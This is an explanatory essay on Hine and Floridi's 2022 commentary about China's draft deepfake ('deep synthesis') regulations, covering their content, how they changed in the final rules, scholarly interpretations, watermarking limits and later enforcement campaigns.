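# Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi on China's deepfake regulations and social stability

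## China's draft rules on synthetic media in 2022

In July 2022 Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi published *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, a three-page commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on China's draft rules for media made with artificial intelligence (AI). Hine researches Chinese AI governance and has a doctorate from the University of Bologna and KU Leuven, according to ChinaFile. Floridi is a philosopher of information who teaches at Yale and Bologna, according to Dartmouth's page *Luciano Floridi*. Hine and Floridi (2022) argued that the draft would make platforms more responsible for keeping society stable, possibly reducing online freedoms, and that it was a sign of the Chinese Communist Party's readiness to defend itself against new technology.

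A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video of a person made with AI, such as a politician's face on an actor's body or a cloned voice used to ask a relative for money. Chinese regulators use a broader and less pejorative term, deep synthesis, for using algorithms such as deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The term covers all deepfakes, as well as chatbot replies, computer-composed tunes and photographs sharpened by software. "Social stability", also an official term, means the absence of unrest and of challenges to public order and Party rule.

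The draft came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes how the CAC grew out of the Party's propaganda system. It began in 2011 as an office for cleaning up the internet and managing online news. It now operates under two names, as a state regulator and as the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Its director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy director of the Party's Central Propaganda Department. This structure makes it hard to separate state rulemaking from Party policy. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 widened the CAC's remit from online content to cybersecurity, data and privacy, and in 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion.

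### What the draft required

The CAC published the draft on 28 January 2022 and took public comments until 28 February, according to the South China Morning Post's *China targets deepfakes in proposed regulation governing deep learning AI technologies*. The draft has 25 articles, which Rogier Creemers translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022).

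Article 2 gives the draft a wide scope. Its list of technologies includes text generation, question-and-answer dialogue, voices, music, faces, image repair and virtual settings, and is expressly open-ended. The draft therefore covered chatbots ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The article also defines a service provider as any organisation that offers deep synthesis services or technical support for them, so a company that licensed a voice-cloning model to an app would have the same duties as the app's operator.

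Article 4 requires providers and users to respect social morals and "adhere to the correct political direction, public opinion orientation, and value orientation". The draft does not define the correct direction, and Article 22, which covers penalties, does not list Article 4 among the provisions it penalizes people for breaching. The phrase reads more like a statement of purpose than a rule that a company could measurably break.

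The draft's bans are in Article 6 and apply to every organisation and individual. Nobody may use deep synthesis to harm national security, destroy social stability, upset social order or violate other people's rights. The article also bans making or spreading information that incites subversion of state power or harms national security and social stability, as well as pornography, "false information", and material that infringes someone's reputation, image, privacy or intellectual property. A video that breaks these rules is illegal even if it carries every label the draft requires. The glossary in Article 23 defines terms as minor as "ambient sound", but not social stability or false information. The draft also has no test of harm or intent for false information, and no exception for satire and fiction.

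Most of the other duties fall on service providers. They bear "entity responsibility" (DigiChina's translation) for information security (Article 7), which means that each company is itself responsible for having working systems for user registration, content management, data security, protecting minors and reviewing its algorithms. Providers must verify users' real identities and may not offer publishing services to unverified users (Article 9).

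A provider must also review, by software or by hand, the data users enter and the results produced (Article 10). It must keep a database of characteristics for recognising "unlawful and harmful" content, and respond to offending users with measures such as warnings, restricted functions, suspension or closure of the account. Because the provider must check the source photograph or typed prompt as well as the result, its review starts earlier than that of a platform that moderates only published posts. The article has no exemption for material that a user makes and keeps private.

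Article 12 requires providers of tools that can significantly edit faces, voices or other biometric features to prompt users to notify the person they are editing and obtain that person's separate consent. The English translation is ambiguous about who must do what, but in the Chinese text the provider must give the prompt and the user must notify the person and get consent. The article does not require the provider to check whether the user did so. Under Article 11, providers of face and voice editing templates must themselves assess the security of those tools, as must providers of tools that edit objects or scenes with a bearing on national security.

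The draft provides for two kinds of marking. Article 13 requires providers to embed a technical mark that does not interfere with use, and to keep logs, so that they can recognise and trace what their tools produced. Article 14 covers labels that the audience can see or hear. In machine-written text the label goes in a place such as the note on sources, in synthetic speech it can be a spoken notice, and in images, video and virtual scenes it must be in a prominent position. These labels are compulsory for services that imitate human writing or voices, generate or swap faces, build immersive scenes, or otherwise generate or significantly change content. For lesser edits, the provider need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Under Article 15, a provider that finds content without a compulsory label must stop transmitting it immediately and may resume only after adding the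 label. Separate labelling measures, in force since September 2025 according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, now govern the marking of AI-generated content.

Article 17 requires providers to set up mechanisms for dispelling rumours. When they discover that a user has made or spread false information with deep synthesis, they must promptly take steps to refute it and file the relevant information with the CAC's offices and other departments. No other article requires providers to report users' content to the authorities without being asked. Under Article 18, providers must also run channels for user appeals and public complaints, but the draft creates no outside body to review their decisions.

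Providers must also file with the authorities within ten working days of starting a service, and then display their filing number (Article 19). They file under the rules on recommendation algorithms (the software that selects what people see online), which came into force on 1 March 2022. A new product with "public opinion characteristics or social mobilization capacity", roughly the power to sway opinion or bring people together for action, needs a security assessment (Article 20). App stores must verify the assessments and filings, and refuse or remove apps that break state rules (Article 16).

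Article 22 contains the draft's own fine, of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,600 to US$16,000 at the time, according to Inquirer Technology's *China issues draft rules for fakes in cyberspace*, 2022). Where no other law sets the penalty, the regulator first issues a warning and orders a correction, and the provider must suspend the business concerned until it complies. The fine follows only if the provider refuses or the circumstances are grave, contrary to news reports that described it as a penalty for first-time offenders. It does not apply to breaches of the content bans, real-name verification, the article on training data and consent, or registration (Articles 6, 9, 12 and 19), which the draft leaves to existing laws and rules. Any violation can still lead to civil or criminal liability. A fine of 100,000 yuan would be negligible to a company of DiDi's size, which would surely worry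 more about the suspension.

### A face-swapped official

Suppose a user uploads a clip to a video app and uses its face-swap tool to put a mayor's face on an actor, who announces that the city's tap water is unsafe. Before the video goes online, the company must verify the user's identity (9) and prompt the user to obtain the mayor's consent (12). It must also review the original clip and the finished video (10), add the embedded mark and keep a log (13), and put a visible label in a prominent place in the picture (14). If a copy without the label appears on the service, the company must stop transmitting it until the label is restored (15).

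Now suppose the water is fine. The video then breaks Article 6 even though it is labelled, because the announcement is false information, and if residents panic it arguably harms social stability too. The company has to deal with the video as the law requires and can close the user's account (10). It must also refute the rumour and file the relevant information with the authorities (17), though the draft does not list what the filing must include. The company will in any case hold the user's verified identity and the logs, and it must supply data when inspectors need it (21).

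The case is harder if the water really is unsafe and the user invented the mayor's speech to draw attention to it. The company must decide whether the fake speech or the true message matters more, and the draft gives no guidance. The company faces suspension if it wrongly leaves the video up, but the draft lists no penalty for wrongly taking it down.

### The reasons the CAC gave

In an explanatory note published with the draft, the CAC first cited a Party plan for 2020 to 2025, which DigiChina translated as *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020), as a mandate for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. (The plan uses the Chinese word for "deep forgery", but the CAC used "deep synthesis" in its own rules.) The CAC wrote that criminals were using the technology to spread illegal information, defame people and commit fraud under other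 people's identities. It said this damaged the public's vital interests and was "even endangering national security and social stability", in Inquirer Technology's translation. The CAC also wanted one dedicated and workable set of rules, because existing rules touched on the subject in several places.

The regulator named social stability as a motive, so Hine and Floridi did not have to infer it. The word "even" suggests that the regulator ranked danger to the state above injury to individuals. But the same sentence also mentions fraud and defamation, and the note gives no figures or cases to show how common any of these harms were. Some of the concern was about the future. In 2019, TechNode quoted Jing Dong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who thought that China had no serious deepfake problem yet but that the technology was getting easier to use and its fakes more sophisticated. Face-swap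 videos had by then caught the attention of the public and of regulators, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024). In March 2021, the South China Morning Post reported, regulators summoned 11 technology companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and told them to review the security of deepfake technology on their platforms.

Much of the draft repeated existing rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), which has governed online audio and video since January 2020, already required providers to verify users' real names, label AI-made material, stop transmitting any that lacked a label and refute rumours. It also banned content harmful to social stability in nearly the same words. The 2022 draft extended these rules to text and virtual scenes, and added the embedded mark, the review of users' inputs, the consent rule, the registration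 of algorithms and a scale of fines.

### From draft to law

The CAC said in its note that it had visited companies, research institutes and universities and held expert seminars before writing the draft. It settled the final text about eight months after the comment period, rewording the bans in Article 6 among other changes. The CAC adopted that text at an internal meeting on 3 November 2022, after the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security had agreed to it. The heads of all three bodies signed the final rules on 25 November. The CAC published them on its website on 11 December, and they took effect on 10 January 2023 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services*, 2022).

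## Hine and Floridi on social stability and the cost to online freedom

Hine and Floridi wrote about the draft while the CAC was still revising it. Besides their claims about platforms and the Party, they write in the abstract that China was moving ahead of the European Union (EU) and the United States in regulating synthetic content. The commentary's full title ends with the question "but at what cost?" This account of their argument relies on the abstract in the University of Bologna's research catalogue and on published discussions of the commentary, none of which gives recommendations. The abstract cites no articles of the draft, so the case below is a reconstruction from the draft's wording.

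### Platforms and social stability

The draft strongly supports the claim about platforms. To obey both the ban on destroying social stability (Article 6) and the duty to review inputs and results (Article 10), a company has to look for threats to social stability before any official or member of the public complains. The research article *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the same arrangement across the Chinese internet. The government delegates censorship to technology companies, which monitor and remove content on their own platforms, and the CAC monitors the companies and may fine them or shut them down.

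The word "more" is also right, but the increase was smaller than it might seem, because the 2019 rules already imposed a nearly identical ban on audio and video platforms.

Inferring a cost to online freedoms takes a further step, which Hine and Floridi hedge with the word "potential". *China's Deepfake Regulations* (2023), an Oxford Martin School notice for a talk on the final rules, notes that the authorities have wide latitude to interpret the bans because social stability is undefined. The draft lists penalties only for leaving too much up, so a company in doubt about a clip will probably take it down. Users who expect this will make fewer such clips, even without an official order. Satire would probably suffer most, because it often puts invented words in the mouths of recognisable officials. Quartz expected the final rules to end deepfakes of Xi Jinping as Winnie-the-Pooh.

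The draft also affects anonymity. *On the Horizon* (2022), a research paper on future kinds of deepfake that appeared two months after the commentary, favoured watermarks that nobody can remove. It also recommended that these marks allow anonymous publication, to protect authors from retribution by abusive governments and organisations. By contrast, the draft's identity checks, embedded marks and logs let officials trace a clip to the person who made it. The same records would help a woman find out who put her face into a pornographic video, but the draft has no separate, stricter test for tracing political speech.

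### The Party's interest in the draft

Of Hine and Floridi's claims, the one about the Party goes furthest beyond the draft's wording. The best evidence for it is the requirement of a "correct political direction" (Article 4), the ban on inciting subversion of state power (Article 6) and the security assessment for products that could sway opinion or bring people together (Article 20). The assessment is especially strong evidence because it depends on a product's possible influence on the public, even if the product has harmed nobody. The CAC's double role as state regulator and Party office also supports the claim, as does the official meaning of social stability, which covers Party rule.

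This argument still infers a rule's purpose from its effect. The consent requirement for edited faces and voices protects ordinary people, and a government with no ruling party to defend might well want it. The abstract's phrase "unique threats" is also open to doubt, because the CAC seems to have applied an old formula to a new technology and then added some measures suited to it, such as the embedded mark.

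In January 2023, when the final rules came into force, two people interviewed by Tech Monitor offered other explanations for their scope and timing. Henry Ajder, an adviser on generative AI and synthetic media, thought the wide scope made sense because lawmaking is slow and a law about current tools would soon be out of date. Rui Ma, a technology analyst, said China wanted to lead in regulating new technology because the first rules made by large markets tend to become a reference point for other countries. Neither explanation accounts for Article 4, but they make the rules' breadth and early timing weaker evidence that the Party was defending itself.

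### Why marks and labels can fail

The same Tech Monitor article reports that in July of the previous year Floridi had identified several obstacles to policing deepfakes in China. It names neither the commentary nor Hine, but the date suggests that the commentary was its source.

One obstacle is that users can remove the marks. An invisible watermark in a video is typically a faint pattern in the pixels that software can read but viewers cannot see. Compressing the video again into a new file discards fine detail that viewers would not miss, and may discard the pattern too. Another AI system can also redraw the frames so that they look much the same but lack the pattern. Metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file alongside the picture, is even easier to remove. A user can edit it or make a new copy without it, for instance by recording the screen.

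Fraudsters have a reason to strip out the mark, while people who share harmless face-swaps do not. Once the mark is gone, the provider will struggle to match the clip with the log that would identify its maker. The draft could therefore take away ordinary users' anonymity while many of the people it was meant to catch remain untraced.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that China has since prohibited people from maliciously removing, altering or concealing the required labels, under its 2025 labelling measures. Regulators can therefore punish the people they catch, but the marks are no harder to remove. European lawmakers faced the same limit, and the EU's AI Act requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. Watermarking is still among the most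 popular technical responses to synthetic media, according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), which notes that Google embeds its own watermark, SynthID, across its commercial AI products.

The other obstacle Floridi identifies is keeping a deepfake offline after a platform has flagged it. People may have saved copies by then, and software searching for the original can miss a cropped or re-encoded copy. Tech Monitor cites a figure of more than 980 million active social media users in China in 2022. Ajder called the available detection tools "fairly unreliable" and warned that even tools with accuracy above 98% would misjudge a huge amount of content.

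An example with invented numbers shows why, and why most of the errors would be genuine posts flagged as fakes. Suppose a platform checks 100 million posts a day, of which 100,000 are deepfakes, with software that judges 98% of the fakes and 98% of the genuine posts correctly. The software catches 98,000 deepfakes and misses 2,000. It also flags nearly 2 million genuine posts, because they far outnumber the deepfakes. If the platform deleted everything the software flagged, it would lose about 20 genuine posts for every deepfake it removed. A company can have people check the flagged posts, but that costs money, and the draft gives it little reason to pay to save a doubtful post.

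### Who decides what is fake

Ajder also worried that officials might deliberately misjudge what is authentic. His main concern about the final rules was that they made the Party the arbiter of what is real and what is fake. He referred to the "liar's dividend", the advantage that convincing fakes give to people who want to deny something real. For example, a politician filmed taking a bribe can say that a computer made the video, and some viewers will believe it. A state with the last word on authenticity can go beyond denial by having the footage removed and prosecuting whoever published it. Ajder said he could "very easily" see officials using laws of this kind against videos of protesters or incriminating footage of politicians. They could also declare a useful fake to be real and order platforms to leave it up.

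Floridi's point that people can remove watermarks makes this worry more serious. If every synthetic video kept its watermark, a protester could cite the lack of one as evidence that footage was genuine. But because watermarks can be removed, an official can claim that someone removed one from the footage, and the protester has no easy way to prove otherwise.

However, Ajder was making a prediction, and he gave no Chinese example. The draft leaves the first decision to the provider, though under the CAC's supervision. Chinese censors could also already suppress content without calling it a deepfake, as they did with the Winnie-the-Pooh memes about six years before the final rules took effect. Finding that a video is fake would give an official a better excuse, because it would discredit the footage and the person who filmed it as well as getting the video removed.

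The danger extends beyond China and deepfake law. Tech Monitor compares the rules with a Singaporean law that lets ministers decide whether online content is false. Critics accuse Singapore's government of using that law unfairly against opposition parties and activists. The review article *Unmasking digital deceptions* similarly warns that compulsory labels in general might let governments silence critics by accusing them of faking videos, whether or not they did.

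### The European Union and the United States

In July 2022, China was ahead of the EU in having a binding labelling rule for online audio and video, in force since January 2020, but the European Commission had been slightly earlier with a proposal for new rules, the AI Act, in 2021. Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the Commission eleven days before the CAC published its draft, said that the proposal would require labels on deepfakes, with exemptions for law enforcement and for freedom of expression and of the arts and sciences. The Chinese draft was not yet law, but it went well beyond labels.

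US federal law was further behind. A 2019 act required intelligence officials to report on machine-manipulated media (U.S. Code). The Hill's *Congress's deepening interest in deepfakes* describes two bills from December 2020 that called for more reports and research. A June 2022 Congressional Research Service report, reproduced by USNI News (2022), still listed the regulation of social media platforms among the matters deepfakes might affect. Several states had gone further and banned pornographic deepfakes made without consent, according to Tech Monitor.

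China's final rules took effect in January 2023, more than three years before the EU's transparency duties, which the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) dates to 2 August 2026. The EU now requires providers of AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on their output, and organisations that publish deepfakes to tell the audience. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The Chinese draft of 2022 required a similar combination of hidden mark and visible notice. The EU's maximum fine is far higher, at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 100,000 yuan in the draft.

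The two laws differ more in what they leave unregulated. In the earlier example of the fake video about the mayor and the tap water, the EU's law requires the maker of the face-swap tool to mark the video. The user need not label it if it is a personal project, even one for social media, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* places personal use outside the Act. A company that made the same video for business would have to disclose that it was a deepfake, but if the video were evidently satire, the company could do so in a way that did not spoil the satire. These duties do not depend on whether the water is safe, and Article 50 contains no duty to refute rumours, verify the user's name or protect social stability.

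US federal law would not apply to the mayor's video. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, covers only intimate images, whether genuine or AI-made forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. Knowingly publishing a forgery of an adult without consent can bring up to two years in prison if the publication causes harm or the publisher intends it to. The offence does not apply if the image shows a matter of public concern. The EU has banned AI systems that create intimate material without consent since 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados.

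Like the Chinese draft, the American act gives platforms a reason to delete when in doubt. A platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that fail to comply. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. American platforms have to judge whether an image is intimate and was published without consent, while Chinese providers must also judge whether content such as a video about tap water threatens social stability.

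## The view that public complaints and companies also shaped the rules

Hine and Floridi attribute the draft to the Party's readiness to protect itself. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) starts from a similar explanation, but its account involves more actors. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worked backwards from the finished rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis to find where each term and requirement came from. He argues that both sets of rules began with official concern about how a new technology affected the making and spread of online content, and that this concern became the core of the final rules.

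In his account, Xi Jinping sets the general direction, while mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies influence the rest. He rejects the idea that Xi and other leaders dictated the details.

### Two face-swapping scandals

In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama, *Legend of the Condor Heroes*, in which he or she had replaced Athena Chu's face with that of the actress Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. Within two days the user had deleted it and apologised. In April a subcommittee of the national legislature, which was debating changes to the civil code, announced an amendment on likeness rights (roughly, a person's rights over the use of their own image). It banned infringing those rights by "using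 information technology fabrication".

The order of events suggests that the public outcry mattered, but Sheehan reports that the subcommittee said "some ministries" had raised the problem of deepfakes, so the request reached the legislators through the bureaucracy. The outcry may well have prompted the ministries, though the evidence for that is mostly the timing.

The scandal also doesn't quite fit Sheehan's claim that content control came first. He himself writes that deepfakes "first arose as a threat to citizen privacy" and likeness rights. His evidence that content control came first is much stronger for recommendation algorithms, which the Party's main newspaper attacked in 2017 for deciding what people read.

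The second, bigger scandal involved Zao, an app released in August 2019. It needed only a few selfies and about ten seconds to put a user's face on an actor's body, according to KrASIA's *Changing faces*. Within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Critics attacked its collection of users' photographs and other data, according to Sixth Tone's *China Passes Landmark Regulation Targeting 'Deepfakes'*, published three years later. The messaging app WeChat soon stopped people from sharing Zao's videos, citing privacy. Journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating the app. In November the CAC and two other bodies issued the rules on online audio and video that already contained much of the later draft.

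Sheehan thinks the 2019 rules were probably a hurried response to Zao, which would explain why they were so vague. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reposted an analysis on its website that praised it for meeting "the urgent demands of the broad masses of people". The CAC's own question-and-answer notice on the rules had a different emphasis, warning that deepfakes could create "political security" risks and harm social stability. It also mentioned people's rights, but not Zao or any other app. The Zao affair may explain why the rules came out that autumn better than it explains why the CAC was worried about politics.

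Sheehan has better evidence of public influence on the rules for recommendation algorithms. In September 2020 a magazine described how delivery apps set delivery times so tight that riders ran red lights to meet them, causing an uproar. The CAC's draft rules of August 2021 included a clause protecting workers whose hours and pay are set by algorithms, and advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason for the clause. He has no comparable testimony about deep synthesis, so the influence of Face Change Bro and Zao remains an inference from the order of events.

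### Tencent's name for deepfakes

Companies could give input from early in the process. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance, whose members include private firms, state-owned companies and universities, to set up a committee on AI and online content. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies for recommendations and for descriptions of software that made or detected deepfakes.

A severe law could have hurt Tencent more than most companies, because it owns WeChat and also runs streaming platforms, a film studio and a large games business. In May 2020 its in-house think tank published a report that described using the word "deepfake" for all AI-generated content as "amateur and unscientific". The think tank proposed "deep synthesis" instead and described uses in entertainment, education and health care. It conceded that the technology could be used for fraud, misinformation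 and election interference, but urged governments not to rush into regulation.

According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before this report. Within two years the CAC was using it instead of "deep forgery", the term in the Party plan. Sheehan does not know how the change came about. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked up the term from policy debates.

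The report may also have backfired. Regulators had been thinking mainly about face-swapping. To show how useful the technology was, Tencent drew their attention to many other kinds of AI-generated media, which the draft then covered. Sheehan acknowledges that the CAC may have intended a wide scope all along. If he is right about Tencent, a company that wanted lighter regulation helped give the CAC authority over chatbots. Corporate influence can therefore increase state control, which is one reason Sheehan's account is easier to reconcile with Hine and Floridi's than it first appears.

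He also writes that the rules give citizens meaningful protection from Chinese companies but not "from the actions of the party-state". Hine and Floridi's worry about online freedoms is largely about that missing protection.

### Chen and Xu's case against "regime survival"

Chen and Xu (2025), in *State, society, and market*, argue more broadly that international scholarship treats almost everything China does in AI governance as serving the Party's survival and ignores whatever does not fit. One of the "simplifications" they cite is Hine and Floridi's paper comparing American and Chinese AI policy, not the deepfake commentary. They argue that social and commercial pressures drive important parts of the system alongside the state.

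Of Hine and Floridi's two case studies, content regulation is the harder test of their thesis. Chinese rules distinguish illegal content, such as calls to overthrow the state, from "undesirable" content, and the deep synthesis rules require providers to look for both. The official list of undesirable content, which includes gore, vulgarity, discrimination and misleading headlines, has eight categories and a catch-all. In 2016 Beijing's internet regulator penalised a well-known news agency for a headline predicting that China would be an unrivalled cyber power by 2050. The headline flattered the state, so the penalty is hard to explain as suppression of criticism.

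Their most detailed example is a hoax from February 2024. A video blogger with millions of followers said that staff at a Paris restaurant had handed her a Chinese pupil's lost homework, and she promised to take it back to the pupil. The video reached tens of millions of people. Journalists and internet users then checked schools with the name on the homework but could not find the pupil, and the blogger admitted that she had staged the story. The police penalised her and a colleague for "spreading online rumours", and the major platforms banned her permanently. Estimates of her lost income range from 20 million to 100 million yuan a year (about US$2.7 million to US$14 million).

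Chen and Xu think the case reflects a social norm against falsehood, which platforms enforce more strictly than the law does because advertisers do not want to be associated with liars. They are surely right that the video did not threaten anyone's hold on power. But the police also acted, under a law against rumours, and platforms may be strict because they fear the regulator as well as their advertisers. The study relies on documents and press reports, so Chen and Xu are inferring a consensus against falsehood from what institutions did. The hoax also did not involve a deepfake.

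The same doubt applies to Chen and Xu's example of ERNIE Bot, a chatbot made by the search company Baidu. Its user agreement prohibits content that "undermines international relations", and they found no obvious legal source for the clause. Baidu may have developed this norm independently, or it may have been cautiously guessing what officials would dislike.

There is little disagreement on the point that matters most to Hine and Floridi, since Chen and Xu accept that the state "clearly" imposed the bans on politically sensitive content. But Chen and Xu's evidence shows that Chinese content regulation also has purposes other than political control.

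### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The CAC had to take public comments and get two ministries to agree before it could finish the rules, so its revisions give some idea of who had influence. The most noticeable revision removed the words "social stability" from Article 6. In AGORA's English translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the article instead bans making or spreading any information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. It also bans using deep synthesis for unlawful activities such as endangering national security, harming the nation's image or disturbing economic and social order.

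The CAC removed those two words along with the rest of the draft's list of forbidden content, which included pornography and violations of reputation, image and privacy, and referred to existing law instead. Inciting subversion therefore remains illegal, as does everything else that other laws prohibit, so the change does not count against Hine and Floridi as it would if the CAC had removed only those two words. The CAC did add a protection for the nation's image, which benefits the state rather than any individual.

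The CAC also kept social stability among its reasons, announcing that misuse of the technology "endangers national security and social stability" (translation quoted in *How China's New Deepfake Rules Restrict Synthetic Media*, 2023). Liu Xin (2022), reporting on the rules for the newspaper Legal Daily, used nearly the same words. The announcement left out the word "even", which had set this danger apart from fraud and defamation in the note on the draft.

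The ban on "false information" became a ban on "fake news information", which sounds narrower and might no longer cover an invented film review. But Article 11 still requires providers to refute false information of any kind and report it to the authorities, so a company that found the face-swapped mayor's false warning about tap water would have much the same duties as before.

Several revisions made the rules easier for companies to live with:

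- Visible labels became compulsory only where content might confuse or mislead the public, and the duty to stop transmitting unlabelled content disappeared.
- Companies that merely supply the technology no longer count as service providers. They have duties on matters such as training data, consent and security assessments, but no duty to verify users or review what they make.
- The draft required every provider to register. The final rules require it only of providers able to sway public opinion or mobilise people, and of their technical suppliers.

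A company commenting on the draft would probably have asked for changes like these, and they fit Sheehan's account of a regulator that consults industry. But he does not say who requested them, and most of the drafting took place in private. The change to registration also fits Hine and Floridi's reading, because the companies that must still register are those that might have political influence.

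It is less clear whom the new penalties favour. The draft's small fines are gone, and Article 22 now refers to other laws, with heavier punishment for violations that have serious consequences.

Other revisions increased official control. The Chinese text of the final rules, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, extends providers' reporting duty from false information to all illegal and undesirable content (Article 10). Article 21 allows officials who find a relatively large security risk to have a provider suspend new registrations, updates or other services, and it does not require a breach of the rules. Anyone who republishes news made with deep synthesis must take it from recognised news sources (Article 6). These changes are the best support in the final text for Hine and Floridi's claim that platforms would carry more responsibility for stability.

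Article 18 bans everyone from using technical means to delete, alter or hide the marks and labels. It took effect more than two years before the labelling measures. The ban helps fraud victims as well as officials who want to trace a satirist. The final rules no longer state that the embedded mark must make content traceable, but providers must still keep logs and verify identities.

The main evidence that public complaints shaped the rules is the changes on fraud and consent. Providers must now have systems to prevent telecom fraud (Article 7). Liu describes criminals who animated stolen photographs or bought voice recordings to impersonate people. The duty to prompt users to get consent now covers any editing of faces and voices, whereas the draft covered only "significant" editing. However, Article 7 no longer mentions protecting minors, Chen and Xu's other case study and their clearest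 example of a policy the public wanted. Other Chinese laws protect minors online, so the omission may mean little.

The ministries for industry and public security co-signed the rules and gained a role in supervising deep synthesis. Sheehan thinks the market regulator probably added a clause against monopolies when it co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms. The public security ministry may similarly have added the fraud clause to the deep synthesis rules, though its new role is also consistent with the view that the rules are about security.

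On balance, the revisions suggest that companies gained relief from some costs while the state kept and expanded its powers over content. That supports Sheehan's account of how the rules came about and Hine and Floridi's account of what the state wanted from them. Companies could also expect to influence the details later. Meng Dan, director of an information engineering institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in Liu's report that the industry still needed to work out standards for the scope of the rules and the form of the labels.

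It is hard to predict a rule's effects from its origins. Officials could suppress satire of themselves with a consent requirement that grew out of a scandal about an actress, or they could leave the ban on harming the nation's image unused. Public pressure for a rule also does not guarantee that the public will benefit from it. After the clause on delivery workers took effect, the two main delivery companies reported that they had loosened their time limits, but Sheehan found anecdotal evidence that the riders' work was still gruelling and precarious.

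## How the rules have been enforced since 2023

AFCEA, an American association for military communications, published an early and scathing assessment of the final rules in its magazine, SIGNAL. *China's Deep Fake Law Is Fake* called the application of the rules "patchy". Its main evidence came from Graphika, a company that studies online disinformation. Graphika had found what it called a state-aligned operation promoting videos of people who did not exist, including an AI-generated news anchor who read a story about gun control in the United States.

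The videos Graphika spotted in late 2022 are weak evidence of lax enforcement, because they predate the rules and the rules cover only services provided in mainland China. At most, the videos suggest that Chinese officials mind deepfakes less when the audience is foreign. The article also treats the draft rules as the final law. It quotes the ban on "destroying social stability" and a maximum fine of $14,500 (about 100,000 yuan), but the CAC had removed both from the final text.

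### The first detention

By May 2023, police in the north-western province of Gansu had detained a man surnamed Hong for using ChatGPT to write a news story about a train crash that never happened. Hamilton (2023), in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*, called this one of the first enforcement actions under the deep synthesis rules. The police said it was the first detention since the rules took effect, according to The China Project's *China makes first ChatGPT-related arrest for fake news*.

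But International Business Times' *China Arrests Man For Using ChatGPT To Generate Fake News* reported that the charge was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". That is an ordinary criminal offence with a maximum sentence of five years, or ten in the most serious cases. The police could have brought the charge without the deep synthesis rules.

Hong had published the story through several accounts on Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform. He had ChatGPT write different versions to get past the platform's duplicate check. An expert interviewed by The China Project noted that the same trick helps keep any unwelcome story in circulation, because censors have to find each new wording. Officials therefore have a reason to worry about machine-written text even when it is true.

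### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, the CAC has enforced its AI rules mainly through Clear and Bright campaigns (Qinglang in Chinese), in which it and its local offices target one kind of online content or conduct for a few months. On 30 April 2025 it announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and on 30 April 2026 it announced a four-month one. In between, it took action against accounts that published unlabelled AI-made content.

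| Action | AI products, websites and apps | Items removed | Accounts acted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase (to 20 June) | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| Unlabelled content (reported February 2026) | not reported | over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| 2026 campaign, first phase (reported 6 July) | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| 2026 campaign, second phase (reported 2 September) | over 2,400 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |

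The 2025 figures come from The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*. They exclude the campaign's second phase, as Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* confirms. The February figures come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

The CAC's two statements for 2026 appear in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The September statement covers the second phase, although Xinhua's English report, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), presents the same numbers as results of the campaign without mentioning phases. The September numbers cannot be a running total, because they report fewer items removed than the July numbers. The two phases together come to about 11.6 million items and 75,000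 accounts, assuming that the CAC counted nothing twice.

The number of items removed rose about sixfold from the first phase of 2025 to the first phase of 2026. The targets changed between the two, so the increase does not measure how much misuse or strictness grew. In 2025 the CAC began with face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels. In 2026 it began with unregistered models, weak content filters, missing labels and "data poisoning", the planting of bad data for AI systems to absorb. It left false information and impersonation to the second phase.

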